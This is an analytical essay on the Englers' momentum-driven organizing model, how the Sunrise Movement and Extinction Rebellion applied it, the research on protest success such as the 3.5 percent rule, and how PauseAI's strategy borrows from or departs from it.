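# Momentum-driven organizing and the movement to pause AI

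## What is momentum-driven organizing?

Momentum-driven organizing is a way of building protest movements in which organizers try to set off large waves of nonviolent protest, keep each wave going for as long as they can, and turn newcomers into members who will stay for the next one. The brothers Mark and Paul Engler, a writer and a community organizer, set out the method in *This Is an Uprising* (2016). According to Mother Jones, two climate groups, the Sunrise Movement and Extinction Rebellion, later drew on it. PauseAI, an international federation of groups that want a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI, cites the book in its 2026 strategy.

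The Englers define momentum-driven organizing as using "the tools of civil resistance" to consciously spark, amplify and harness mass protest. These tools are strikes, boycotts, sit-ins and other organized, unarmed refusals to cooperate. The definition comes from the book's conclusion, which Truthout printed as *We Need to Consciously Spark, Amplify and Harness Mass Protest*. More broadly, the Englers think that people can learn to bring about mass protest and teach others to do the same, whereas journalists tend to describe it as spontaneous.

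Paul Engler came to this view through the failure of the global justice movement. He took part in its protests around the turn of the century and saw it collapse after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then learned the slower work of union organizing in Los Angeles. Movement Metrics Research's *Overview*, drawing on a training guide, reports that in 2006 he brought Ivan Marović, a leader of the Serbian student movement Otpor, to a training for immigrant-rights leaders. Carlos Saavedra, who attended, later helped him found Momentum, an institute that trains activists and helps them start new movements. Momentum held its first trainings in 2014, and within five years more than 1,500 activists in at least 30 states had attended them, according to VICE's *These Activists Are Training Every Movement That Matters* (2019). A tenth-anniversary edition of the book came out in February 2026, according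 to Mark Engler's *Latest Book* (2026).

### Organization against disruption

In the late 1960s George Lakey taught at a small graduate school for activists. Saul Alinsky, the Chicago organizer who founded modern American community organizing, came every year to argue with the students. Lakey recalls these arguments in *Using momentum to build a stronger movement*, his Waging Nonviolence review of the Englers' book. The students demanded to know how Alinsky's local victories over stop signs would ever change larger institutions. Alinsky asked how they developed leaders and whether their headlines ever produced a solid organization. The Englers try to give each side what it lacks.

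Alinsky began organizing in the 1930s among the families who lived behind Chicago's meatpacking plants. His neighborhood council packed officials' offices with residents and marched past officials' homes, and it claimed credit for street repairs, regular garbage collection and lunches for 1,400 children. The Englers describe how organizers in his tradition work in *Would Saul Alinsky Break His Own Rules?* An organizer starts from institutions that people already belong to, especially churches, and asks residents what they need. The group then picks a demand small enough to win, so that its members get used to winning together. Alinsky would not hire an organizer until he had raised at least two years of that person's salary.

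Alinsky complained that protest movements left too little behind. "Periodic mass euphoria around a charismatic leader is not an organization," he said in 1965, with Martin Luther King Jr. in mind. But only a handful of his own groups survived longer than three years, which weakens his complaint. His successor, Ed Chambers, had to work out how to make such groups last.

The Englers call this side of the debate structure-based organizing, which means building lasting organizations, person by person, to win concrete demands for their members. The term covers unions as well as neighborhood groups, and the labor organizer Jane McAlevey developed its most exact procedures for unions. Workers begin with a power analysis. As a profile from Rutgers SMLR, a school of labor relations, explains, they identify the person who could grant their demands, often not the obvious target, and work out what leverage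 they have over that person. Next they look for what McAlevey called organic leaders, the workers whom colleagues "already respected", in the words of Against the Current (2021). These leaders are hard to spot, and McAlevey told The Nation that the way to find out whether a campaign has them is to test whether they can get a supermajority of co-workers to sign a petition saying that they will march on the chief executive.

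McAlevey called such exercises structure tests. They increase in risk, from coming to a meeting, to wearing a button at work, to walking out. *Passing the structure test*, an article on her methods in a Canadian journal for university staff, puts the ideal turnout at 90 percent or more. The organizer learns what share of a known list of people took part. If 185 of a hospital's 200 nurses sign, the union knows roughly how a strike would go and which 15 people to talk to first. An organizer would learn much less from a crowd of 185 in a public square, because there is no list to compare it with.

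Frances Fox Piven, a political scientist and sociologist, held nearly the opposite view to Alinsky's. She and Richard Cloward studied four American movements for *Poor People's Movements* (1977): the unemployed of the early Depression, the industrial strikers of the 1930s, the southern civil rights movement, and the welfare-rights activists of the 1960s and 70s. They argued that poor people have too little money and influence to gain much through elections and lobbying, but can break the rules that keep institutions running, and that the disorder pushes political leaders into concessions. In Truthout's *Can Frances Fox Piven’s Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?* the Englers retell the most provocative part of the argument, that organizers in all four movements were so intent on building their membership groups that they blunted protests they might have spread. Union leaders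 of the 1930s, on this account, mostly worked to limit strikes.

This left would-be organizers with little to do. Piven and Cloward thought that uprisings come out of particular historical circumstances and that nobody can order one up; the most they advised was to "always proceed as if protest were possible." Here the Englers part company with them. Circumstances matter, they reply, but so does skill: judging when people are ready, staging an act of disobedience that catches the public's attention, knowing how to raise the stakes once a protest is under way. (Piven was not offended. The Englers print her endorsement on the book's website.)

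How much skill matters is an empirical question, and the book's evidence is mainly case histories, many of them famous because the movement won. These histories can make it plausible that skill helped the winners, but they provide little evidence of how many capable organizers did the same things and were ignored.

### The cycle, step by step

The Englers' solution is a hybrid organization that combines mass protest with enough structure to last through several waves of protest. Their leading example is Otpor ("Resistance"), which students founded in October 1998, when the Serbian dictator Slobodan Milošević seemed secure. Two years later, a mass mobilization drove him from office (Kurtz 2010, *Otpor and the Struggle for Democracy in Serbia (1998-2000)*).

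Before any protest, founders fix the strategy, story and rules that will let local groups act without central direction. The Englers call this movement DNA. Otpor's founders chose to focus on defeating Milošević and securing free elections, a single aim that people of very different politics could share. They settled on a brand and a set of tactics that anyone could pick up, and they kept changing their spokespeople so that no celebrity would emerge. They planned to start with small acts of defiance, then call for elections, unite the opposition behind one candidate, get out the vote, monitor the count independently, and organize mass noncompliance if Milošević refused to go. According to Progress Pond's *This Is An Uprising*, a blog summary that quotes the Englers' book at length, the Englers' reason for so much preparation is that a movement without a central hierarchy often needs stricter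 guidelines than one with a boss to settle disputes.

A trigger event then draws wide public attention to an issue and makes people take sides. It may come from outside the movement, like an industrial accident or a police killing, or the movement may create it. Otpor, for example, set out to build a network that could produce its own spikes of unrest.

Public attention to most shocking events fades within days, so organizers follow the trigger with escalation. The Momentum training guide, which Movement Metrics Research's *Doing the work* adapts, measures escalation by disruption and sacrifice. Disruption interrupts daily life and gets attention. Sacrifice, such as accepting arrest or a beating without hitting back, gives the protesters moral authority. The two have to increase together because disruption alone turns bystanders against the protesters. Lakey remembers helping to block a city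 street on a Friday afternoon and shrugging off the drivers who could not pick up their children from school. He takes from the Englers the idea that protesters can offset the hardship they cause if they visibly accept greater hardship themselves.

Escalation polarizes opinion, and the Englers intend it to. It forces people who had no view to form one. Some become passive supporters, who agree with the cause but do nothing about it. The model aims above all for active support, meaning people who protest, donate, recruit or vote on the issue. The opposition grows too. The guide accepts this and predicts that the angriest opponents will isolate themselves from the general public, but that may not happen.

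Absorption is the Englers' word for turning people who arrive during a surge into lasting members and leaders. Newcomers leave as fast as they came unless somebody gives them something to do. In *Need More People Power in Times of Crisis?*, Paul Engler borrows a thought experiment from two fellow trainers. Ten people come to your office the day after a good protest, and you arrange a conversation with each of them. After the next protest, 200 people come. Then a national scandal breaks and thousands come. Unions and community groups usually develop leaders through one-on-one mentoring, but Engler estimates that a lead organizer can mentor one or two dozen people at most.

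His answer is mass training, again modeled on Serbia. Otpor's course ran Monday to Friday in the evenings, typically with seven or eight recruits. Recruits became members only after they had planned and carried out a protest of their own at the end of the course. The founders wrote the course down and soon stopped teaching it themselves. By the time Otpor had 20,000 members, its chapters had more trouble finding rooms than trainers. Training that many people eight at a time takes 2,500 week-long courses, too many for the founders to teach themselves. By May 2000 Otpor had organized in more than 100 towns, according to the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict.

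After absorption the movement goes quiet while its members train and plan. The guide warns trainees that this stage can feel low in energy, and that people who don't see it as part of a cycle may get discouraged. Then another trigger occurs, or the movement creates one, and the cycle begins again with more people.

Otpor is a favorable case for the model because it had one hated opponent and an election at which to beat him. Kurtz, who admires the group, says its organizers inspired the final mobilization and "in many ways shaped" it, which is a more careful claim than saying they caused it.

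### Symbolic demands, nonviolence and pillars of support

A momentum-driven campaign may choose a demand because it dramatizes an injustice, even if the concession would be worth little, whereas Alinsky's followers choose demands they can win. In a 2014 essay for Waging Nonviolence, the Englers use Gandhi's salt campaign as their model. In 1930, while the leaders of the Indian National Congress were preoccupied with constitutional questions, Gandhi proposed to defy the law that forbade Indians to collect their own salt. One newspaper wrote that it was hard not to laugh. But everyone had to buy salt and understood the grievance, since the tax could cost a laborer with a family up to two weeks' wages a year. The campaign led to as many as 100,000 arrests. The settlement that followed kept the salt law, with an exception for poor people on the coast, and made no commitment on independence.

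The Englers call that a success because they judge a campaign by whether it wins more popular support for the cause and leaves the movement better able to escalate again. Both can be measured, at least in principle, with polls and membership figures. Without such figures, the standard is too easy to meet, since the leaders of almost any failed campaign can say that it raised awareness. The kinds of demand can also overlap. The Momentum guide cites the Fight for $15, which asked for a specific minimum wage and made it stand for the idea that work should pay enough to live on.

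The rule of nonviolence follows from the same concern with public support. The Englers defend it on practical rather than pacifist grounds. Otpor's founders renounced violence because they expected Milošević to slaughter them if they took up arms. Paul Engler gives the example of a trade protest in Quebec City, where some demonstrators threw Molotov cocktails at police inside an area the organizers had declared nonviolent. Many of the unions and churches in the coalition pulled out, he says in a training summarized in The Ecologist's *Movement power*. He counts property destruction as violence too, and he rejects the phrase "diversity of tactics," which he takes to mean that anything goes. A decentralized movement has to make this rule part of its DNA, because no one at the center can stop a local group from breaking it.

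The Englers' explanation of how public opinion turns into power starts with Gene Sharp, the theorist of civil resistance, who argued in 1973 that even dictators depend on the cooperation of the people they rule. Critics objected that Sharp made power sound like a matter of personal consent and neglected institutions. Robert Helvey, a retired US Army colonel, responded in 2004 with the idea of pillars of support, the institutions and groups whose cooperation keeps a government, company or policy in place, such as the army, the courts, the press, the churches and business. In *When the Pillars Fall*, the Englers compare them to the columns of a Roman temple. The roof may hold if one or two are removed, but it collapses all at once when enough are gone. This would explain why years of protest can seem to achieve nothing until shortly before they succeed.

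The pillars model fits a dictatorship well, because at some point soldiers either shoot or refuse to. For democracies, the Englers rely on a looser mechanism, in which changed opinion spreads through professions, churches and the entertainment business until politicians and judges follow. Their main example is same-sex marriage in the United States, where support in Gallup polls rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 46 percent in 2007. The example illustrates pillars giving way, but it is weak evidence for mass protest because, as the Englers concede, the campaigners did not rely mainly on protest or civil disobedience.

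### Moments of the whirlwind

The high point of the cycle is called the moment of the whirlwind, a phrase from Nicholas von Hoffman, one of Alinsky's lieutenants in Chicago. In 1961 white mobs in Alabama attacked the Freedom Riders, activists who rode interstate buses through the South to challenge segregation. Some of the riders then asked von Hoffman to host a public appearance. He had little hope for it, because a few years earlier he had gone to a rally against a lynching and found nobody else there. He booked a church gymnasium, and the crowd filled the gym, the foyer and the stairs, with more people outside listening to loudspeakers. Von Hoffman telephoned Alinsky in the middle of the night and told him to drop their existing plans, saying that this was "the moment of the whirlwind" and that "we are no longer organizing but guiding a social movement." Alinsky, though deeply skeptical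 of movements, agreed at once. Their group later ran its own bus caravan, which produced the largest single voter registration that City Hall had ever seen.

The Englers define a moment of the whirlwind as a short surge of protest that follows one or more trigger events and spreads beyond the control of any organization. They identify five traits of these moments in their 2025 essay in Waging Nonviolence.

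Momentum-driven organizing relies on trigger events that polarize the public, usually several in succession. The Freedom Riders planned frequent bus stops so that there could be a confrontation in each town. James Farmer, one of the organizers, said that they acted with "the specific intention of creating a crisis."

It also brings in active supporters from outside existing groups. When a union wants a crowd, a top organizer calls ten committee leaders and each of them calls ten members, so the organizer can trace all 100 people back through the structure. In a whirlwind, the size of the crowd depends on how the public reacts to the trigger, and veterans don't recognize many of the people who come.

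Third, action becomes viral and decentralized. Two weeks into Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 encampment against economic inequality, police made mass arrests on the Brooklyn Bridge. The organizers used the attention to call on people everywhere to start their own camps. More than 1,500 camps eventually formed worldwide, with almost no central planning.

Whirlwinds are temporary, too. Reporters lose interest, participants burn out and go back to their jobs, and opponents recover from their surprise. Few Occupy camps lasted more than two or three months.

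Finally, the effects are often indirect, and observers have to track them over time. Long after commentators have declared a surge dead, it may change what the public thinks is possible, or people who took part may start new groups. This may well be true, but it also lets believers say of any failed movement that its effects have yet to show. Testing the claim requires naming a specific effect and a date by which to look for it.

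### The measure of momentum

In the same essay, the Englers define momentum as the number of a movement's active supporters times how often they mobilize. A hypothetical group with 2,000 active supporters who each turn out twice a month has a momentum of 2,000 × 2 = 4,000 turnouts a month. If a trigger event brings in 6,000 new people and everybody turns out four times a month for a few weeks, momentum rises to 8,000 × 4 = 32,000. Supporters have quadrupled and frequency has doubled, so momentum has grown eightfold. A whirlwind feels so sudden partly because both factors jump together.

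Then the excitement fades and the rate drops back to twice a month. If all 6,000 newcomers have left, the group's momentum returns to 4,000, where it began. If the group has kept a third of them, it has 4,000 supporters and a momentum of 8,000, and it will enter the next surge at double its old size. On these figures, any lasting gain from the peak of 32,000 depends entirely on how many newcomers stay.

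The formula gives the same weight to a person who attends a legal rally and a person who goes to jail, although the Englers' own account of escalation depends on the difference. McAlevey's tests, by contrast, are designed to measure how much risk people will take and what share of a workforce will take it together.

Multiplying supporters by frequency also leaves out leverage. In another invented case, 300 students who march four times in a month score 1,200 and 300 crane operators who strike once score 300, but only the operators can close a port. An interviewer in *How to Build a Fighting Labor Movement with Jane McAlevey*, on McAlevey's website, summarizes her view that workers win by acting in overwhelming numbers and using all the leverage they have, both in the workplace and in the community around it. The score only partly measures numbers and doesn't measure leverage at all. It also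 ignores the movement's opponents. Polarization makes them more active too, so a movement whose momentum has doubled may be losing ground if its opponents' momentum has tripled.

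## Did it work for the groups that tried it?

The best evidence of how the model works in practice comes from two climate groups, the Sunrise Movement in the United States and Extinction Rebellion in Britain. The founders of both studied the model before they started, and insiders later wrote frankly about what went wrong. Both groups took off within weeks of each other in autumn 2018, and both had dropped their original plans by the end of 2022.

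### The Sunrise Movement

Twelve young people started Sunrise, and the founding team trained at Momentum, Paul Engler and Carlos Saavedra's institute. *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2*, by two of the founders, Dyanna Jaye and William Lawrence (2022), describes how the group tried one tactic after another in 2017 and much of 2018. Members knocked on doors, spoke in schools and built "Climate Legacy Time Capsules," which Jaye and Lawrence now think were probably not worth the trouble. Birddogging, in which a young person confronts a politician face to face while somebody films it on a phone, worked much better. It took few people and hardly any training, and the best videos went viral.

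On 13 November 2018, 200 Sunrise activists sat in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democrats' leader in the House of Representatives, to demand a Green New Deal, a large federal program for clean energy and jobs. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a seat in Congress, joined them. Over 100 local actions followed a week later in dozens of states, and 1,500 people came to a second round of sit-ins in Washington in December. Sunrise grew from at most about twenty local chapters, or hubs, before the first sit-in to hundreds by spring 2019. Twenty of the 25 Democrats running for president endorsed the main policies of the Green New Deal.

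So far this closely follows the Englers' cycle of a trigger event, escalation and then a rush of recruits. But the sit-in that set off the surge came after months of slow work. The 200 people in Pelosi's office were nearly all of Sunrise's active leaders, not newcomers drawn by the news. Most had come through a fellowship in which more than 70 young adults lived together in eight houses for three or six months and campaigned in the midterm elections. In the third part of *Understanding Sunrise*, Lawrence and Jaye think that Sunrise would not have had enough people for the sit-in without those houses.

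In August 2019 Sunrise's leaders considered a wave of local campaigns, which might have given the hubs deeper roots, but decided to stay with the national campaign. For 2020 they planned to hold disruptive climate strikes in April, turn out young voters in November, and finish with the largest student strike yet, called the Mass Youth Uprising. By the end of March, Bernie Sanders, whom Sunrise had endorsed for president, had no real hope of the nomination, COVID-19 had made mass gatherings impossible, and Sunrise had no other plan. Its members made millions of calls for congressional candidates that year, but the hubs drifted apart. Some took up local campaigns or pandemic relief, and others dissolved.

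Jaye and Lawrence attribute this partly to the training, not just to bad luck. They had wanted to build the hybrid that Momentum promised. The training described mass protest and structure-based organizing and presented Otpor as an example of combining them, but it offered no step-by-step template for doing the same in the United States. Engler and Saavedra had experience in union and community organizing but did not teach it in depth, and most trainees knew only protest. Trainees took home a loop, "Act, Recruit, Train." Jaye and Lawrence point out that a group that only repeats this loop belongs entirely to the mass-protest tradition. It never does a power analysis, looks for organic leaders or runs a structure test.

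Sunrise filled the gap with electoral canvassing and distributed organizing, in which a central team plans a campaign and hands out the work, mostly online, to anyone who volunteers. This worked very well for holding hundreds of rallies at three weeks' notice. New members loved it, but those who stayed longer found the cycles repetitive and saw that they mostly reached the kind of people who usually turn up.

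The founders' other complaint is about power inside the movement. Trainers told newcomers that hubs were fully autonomous, which was true, but did not mention that a steering committee of about ten people, seven of them founders, controlled the money, the press message and the national campaigns. Lawrence and Jaye call this "a lie of omission." Paid staff grew from a dozen in 2018 to over 100 in 2020, and volunteers came to matter less. When members asked for a say, the leaders set up committees to study the problem and rejected anything that would have reduced their authority. Liao (2023), who took part in both a local hub and the national teams, recalls in *Reflections* that internal politics depended on whom you knew. Volunteers organized a Movement Democracy Project in the spring of 2021, and Jaye and Lawrence both resigned from the leadership that year. They now think members should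 choose the leaders and regularly renew the strategy.

This criticism applies to the idea of movement DNA itself. A strategy fixed in advance helps only while it fits the circumstances. Sunrise's strategy stopped fitting in March 2020, and the members had no accepted procedure for choosing a new one.

The pandemic would have hurt any group that depended on crowds, and Sanders was defeated in the same month, so the collapse of the 2020 plan is weak evidence against the model. But some of the trouble started earlier. Hubs were already tired of pressing the same members of Congress in late 2019, and the friction between volunteers and leaders began around the same time. Jaye and Lawrence still believe the 2020 plan would have achieved something good without COVID. They also say that, given another chance at 2019, they would put more into local organizing.

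A defender of the Englers can reply that nobody really tried the hybrid. The two founders more or less agree, since they describe Sunrise as a cross between mass protest and electoral work. But if Sunrise was not a hybrid in 2020, it was not one in 2018 either, so its famous surge cannot count as a success for the hybrid. It is also awkward that a team trained at the model's own institute wanted to follow the model but could not work out how.

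Sunrise was half a success by the Englers' standard, since it won public support but ended up less able to escalate. Climate change became a top priority for the Democratic Party, and Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022. Lawrence and Jaye call the act the movement's biggest legislative victory, and they say its biggest loss was the decline of its ranks.

### Extinction Rebellion

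Extinction Rebellion drew on the model just as directly. Co-founder Gail Bradbrook attended a training by Saavedra in 2017, according to The Ecologist's *Lessons from Extinction Rebellion*. The second of the group's ten principles commits it to mobilizing 3.5 percent of the population, using ideas such as "momentum-driven organising."

Extinction Rebellion launched on 31 October 2018 and occupied five bridges in central London on 17 November. Douglas Rogers, who joined in those weeks, describes in The Ecologist's *How Extinction Rebellion 'reaped a whirlwind'* how a team from Manchester waited nervously in a café for the signal to block Waterloo Bridge, and came out to find that a crowd of newcomers had already walked onto it. The organizers had already set the next big date, 15 April 2019, so they could give every new recruit something to prepare for. They expected a quiet December, but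 people went home and started local groups all over the country. Rogers also notes that the founders took the action cycle from the model but hardly any of its account of structure-based organizing. Extinction Rebellion, like Sunrise, therefore mainly tested the protest half of the model.

Three years later, Extinction Rebellion UK was still far from mobilizing 3.5 percent of the population, which Fortune (2021) calculated as over two million people in the United Kingdom. In *XR UK Strategy 2022* (2022), the group conceded that it had not reached its original aim and promised to change that within the year. It wanted at least 3,000 people in civil resistance in April, regional uprisings in the summer and a bigger return to London in September, all supported by a door-to-door recruitment drive called Project 3.5. In the full version of the strategy, Extinction Rebellion UK (2022) admitted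 that local groups needed reviving after the pandemic, but still called 3.5 percent "totally achievable."

On the last day of 2022, Extinction Rebellion's British group announced that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as a main tactic. *Extinction Rebellion Has a Whole New Strategy. Will It Work?* (Hymer, 2023) reported that the group now hoped to bring 100,000 people to surround Parliament in April 2023. With a week to go, only 25,000 had pledged to come, according to The Ecologist's *XR at the crossroads*. About 60,000 turned up. ZNetwork (2023) described it as potentially the biggest climate demonstration in British history, but found almost no press coverage and no noticeable change in what the government did. The crowd was less than 3 percent of the number the group's old aim required.

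Extinction Rebellion UK's *Theories of Change*, written as the group prepared its plan for 2025-26, says the 2022 strategy put everything into mass mobilization to test it, and "it didn't work." It says the group would no longer rely on momentum-driven organizing "to drag people out onto the street under our banner." The group's strategists now want what they call cultural momentum, which is visible support from many different parts of society. They still count the older ideas as part of the group's DNA, and they accept that mass mobilization may work for single-issue campaigns with limited goals.

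Few movements set a numerical target and then admit that they missed it, so Extinction Rebellion's failure to get anywhere near two million people is valuable evidence. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the strategists suggest. The group could not raise such a crowd with this plan after a pandemic and three years of public controversy, and its experience cannot show what the crowd would have achieved.

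### Where the 3.5 percent comes from

The 3.5 percent figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist now at Harvard, who compiled data with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The campaigns had "maximalist" goals, such as overthrowing a government, expelling an occupier or seceding. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Chenoweth went back to the data and said in a 2013 TEDx talk that no campaign had failed once 3.5 percent of the population had taken part in a peak event. According to the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, the figure refers to the people visible at one event, usually a mass demonstration, and not everyone who joined in over the years.

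In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth cautions that the number is a statistic about past movements, "not necessarily a prescriptive one." At least one movement passed the threshold and failed decisively. Over 6 percent of Bahrain's population took part at the peak of the 2011-2014 uprising there. Most of the nonviolent movements that won did so with less than 3.5 percent. Chenoweth adds that organization, strategic leadership and staying power probably matter about as much as numbers, and often have to come first.

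Another of Chenoweth's warnings applies particularly to Extinction Rebellion. The movements in the data did not know about the 3.5 percent figure, so they were not aiming for it, and their crowds usually reflected much broader support. A group that aims for 3.5 percent may get that many people into the streets without the broader support, and then the past pattern may not hold.

The rule may not apply to reform campaigns in democracies. The strategists at Extinction Rebellion UK wrote that Chenoweth had ruled out applying it to "mature Western democracies." The Commons Library quotes a milder caution, that the findings come from struggles over regime change and self-determination and may not carry over to movements with other goals. Either caution would cover Extinction Rebellion, which was asking an elected government to reach net zero emissions by 2025 and to set up a citizens' assembly.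 Such a government rarely needs soldiers to clear a crowd, and can often let a march end by itself and then wait for the next election.

### Testing momentum with numbers

In *The Physics of Dissent and the Effects of Movement Momentum* (2019), the political scientists Chenoweth and Belgioioso use a formula for momentum similar to the Englers'. They borrow it from physics, where momentum is mass times velocity. Mass is the number of protesters on a given day per thousand inhabitants, and velocity is the number of protest events in the country over the previous seven days. They count events regardless of who organized them, whereas the Englers count how often a movement's own supporters turn out.

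They tested the idea on daily data from African countries from 1990 to 2014, with over 295,000 observations. They looked at whether a leader lost power by irregular means (against the established rules), which happened 45 times. They excluded assassinations and palace coups unrelated to popular revolt, and kept 24 cases in which dissidents had called for the leader to go within the previous three months.

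Leaders were more likely to fall when momentum was higher. The predicted probability more than tripled between the lowest and highest momentum in the data, although it stayed small on any one day. The effect of turnout depended on the number of events. In the main model, one more protester per thousand inhabitants changes the log-odds of the leader's exit by −0.074 + 0.003 × V, where V is the number of events in the past week. The change is −0.044 at 10 events and +0.076 at 50. It turns positive at around 25 events, though the estimates are too rough to pin down the exact point. A variant of the model that put turnout on a logarithmic scale gave similar results, with no level of turnout improving the odds at or below the median of 28 events a week. On these figures, a single enormous march in an otherwise quiet week would not make the leader more likely to fall.

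There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Chenoweth and Belgioioso say they found a correlation and cannot show a cause, and people may well protest because a leader already looks likely to fall. They also counted riots as nonviolent events. When they left riots out, the estimate in the main model barely changed but was no longer statistically significant, and the same happened in one of two further models. They attribute only four of the 24 exits to popular protest and 16 to removal by the military. They read such removals as soldiers shifting their loyalty under pressure from protesters, as the pillars-of-support theory predicts, but some may have been the work of ambitious officers who found the unrest convenient. Finally, Sunrise wanted Congress to pass a law, and a study of fallen presidents provides little evidence about whether protest can achieve that.

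### Falling success rates and missing failures

Data on reform movements are newer, and they are discouraging. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) covers 2,734 episodes of protest and conflict around the world from 1955 to 2018, with both reformist and maximalist goals. Each episode lasted over a week and involved at least a thousand people. In a talk at Columbia University, *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth (2025) said the two had found that opponents have defeated campaigns for things like wages, civil rights and the environment at increasing rates over the past couple of decades. The share of these campaigns that get everything they ask for is basically flat, and significant partial concessions have become rarer.

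Campaigns to bring down governments are doing worse as well. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, find that the success rate of nonviolent ones began to fall in 2001. Chenoweth thinks autocrats have learned from one another how to keep their police loyal, control the news and divide their opponents. This is plausible for dictatorships but explains less about a failed wage campaign in a democracy. Some of the trend could also come from a change in the mix of campaigns. If social media has made it easier to gather a thousand people for a week, the data will include more weak campaigns, and the failure rate will rise even if protest works as well as it ever did.

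These figures do not separate groups that followed the Englers' model from groups that did not, but they are relevant to what a new reform group should expect. Most of the famous victories in *This Is an Uprising* date from times when movements won more often, so a group that copied those campaigns perfectly today might still face worse odds.

The past success rate of such movements is also hard to know, because failures are less likely to be recorded. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-examined the Chenoweth and Stephan data to check their best-known claim, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. A campaign that topples a government gets recorded whatever its methods, and so does a failed civil war, but a peaceful movement that fades away may not. An earlier critic, Fabrice Lehoucq, had named 13 South American campaigns he thought the dataset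 should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

Dworschak then tested how many such omissions it would take to make nonviolence's advantage statistically insignificant. He took the most comprehensive of the original models that still showed a significant advantage, which used 134 campaigns, and added made-up nonviolent failures that resembled real ones. He repeated this 10,000 times for each number of additions. One extra failure was usually enough. He concludes that these data cannot establish whether nonviolence works better, not that civil resistance fails or that violence works better. When he stopped controlling for campaign size, which is arguably one of the ways in which nonviolence helps, the advantage held up better against missing failures, but other variables that the model left out could still explain it.

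One missing case can matter that much even in a dataset whose compilers searched for failures, and the problem is far worse for a handful of celebrated stories. Suppose 50 groups copy Otpor's methods and two win. Someone who studies only the two winners will find Otpor's methods in both and be impressed. But if two in 50 of the groups that had never heard of Otpor also won, the methods made no difference, and a historian who looks only at winners can't tell whether that happened.

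Sunrise and Extinction Rebellion are better evidence than Otpor in one respect, because they adopted the model before anyone knew whether they would succeed. But people still chose them as examples afterwards because they grew. A fairer test would cover every group that Momentum's trainees launched, including those that soon gave up.

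## What have AI-pause groups taken from it?

AI-pause groups have taken little directly from the Englers. PauseAI borrowed one idea, the moment of the whirlwind, but departs from most of the rest of the model. PauseAI leaders Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes explain their strategy in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a post from about June 2026 that is also a fundraising appeal. Fournes, a former AI engineer, is the group's chief executive. The post does not cover PauseAI US, which has its own leaders and approach.

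### Five conditions for a pause

Da Rui and Fournes begin with an imaginary meeting in which a policy expert briefs a member of the European Parliament. She more or less believes the warning but does nothing, because no voters write to her about AI and acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting. Da Rui and Fournes say they met the same problem at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. They conclude that politicians need a constituency for AI safety, made up of voters they can see and count.

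In their view a pause requires an international treaty, and a treaty requires five conditions:

1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and governance framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden opening into political action.

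PauseAI works on the mandate, the political will and the capacity to use an opening. It mostly leaves elite opinion and the technical framework to credible experts and policy organizations.

Da Rui and Fournes draw on the Englers when discussing the fifth condition. They expect the opening to follow some event, and they cite *This Is an Uprising* for the idea that a single trigger can bring a surge of people far beyond a movement's usual base. They use the phrase "moments of the whirlwind" once more, in a list of developments that could speed up PauseAI's growth. They don't explicitly draw on the Englers' ideas about escalation, polarization or movement DNA.

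Most of their theory comes from other writers. They follow the movement strategist Bill Moyer in dividing a movement's work among citizens, change agents, reformers and rebels, and they cast PauseAI as the change agent that organizes concerned citizens. They use Charles Tilly's idea that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They share Hahrie Han's view that groups build more lasting power by developing their members than by just turning them out for an event. They also cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a risky 1964 civil rights campaign. It found that applicants who went had more ties to other participants than those who withdrew, although both groups believed in the cause. Han and McAdam both point toward patient work through personal relationships, which is closer to structure-based organizing than to mass protest.

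Readers of the post objected that a government had recently restricted an AI model without a mass movement behind the decision. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without a public constituency. He still argues that even sympathetic politicians would not sustain an international pause without pressure, because it would go against both a powerful industry and governments' wish for supremacy. He adds that if a leader can act overnight without public backing, another leader can reverse the decision just as quickly.

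### PauseAI and the model, part by part

The Englers want organizers to create triggers, as the Freedom Riders did, as well as wait for them, but PauseAI mostly waits. It built a rapid-response system to reach volunteers when news breaks. By June 2026 it had used the system once, when the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos. Volunteers said the message helped them understand the news and explain it to people they knew, which is useful but far short of a surge of protest. PauseAI does time campaigns to scheduled events. For an AI summit in India, 12 national groups got supporters to send thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries.

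The two approaches differ most on polarization. The Englers want escalation to force people to take sides. Da Rui and Fournes list polarization among the things that could ruin a fast-growing movement, and they choose language and allies that people across the mainstream political spectrum can accept. Fournes gives the example of someone who wants to impress a date and picks a crowded restaurant over an empty one that may be better, because nobody gets blamed for following a crowd. He thinks many people, including politicians, are privately worried about AI and will say so once enough respectable people have said it first. If he is right, PauseAI can grow by making existing opinions visible, without having to force new ones. But private agreement is only passive support, and a campaign designed to alarm nobody may struggle to turn it into active support.

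PauseAI's protests are orderly. Da Rui and Fournes call them "solution-oriented and mainstream-coded" and use them to show how large and serious the constituency is. The Momentum guide measures escalation by disruption and sacrifice, and these protests involve very little of either. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives another reason to hold them, which is that even small protests can get very good media coverage because the subject is relatively new. That advantage will probably shrink as AI protests become common.

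PauseAI most resembles the Englers' model in its discipline, though da Rui and Fournes do not credit them for it. Every national group adopts the same mission, values, public positions and code of conduct, and may add to them but not contradict them. This resembles movement DNA, but the Englers rely on DNA because nobody at the center can stop a local group from breaking the rules. PauseAI's global organization can enforce its rules by revoking the brand license that lets national groups use its name. In June it was also arranging to control the web domains and social media channels that the groups depend on. Local groups pass regional press requests to their national team, and important ones go to the global communications director.

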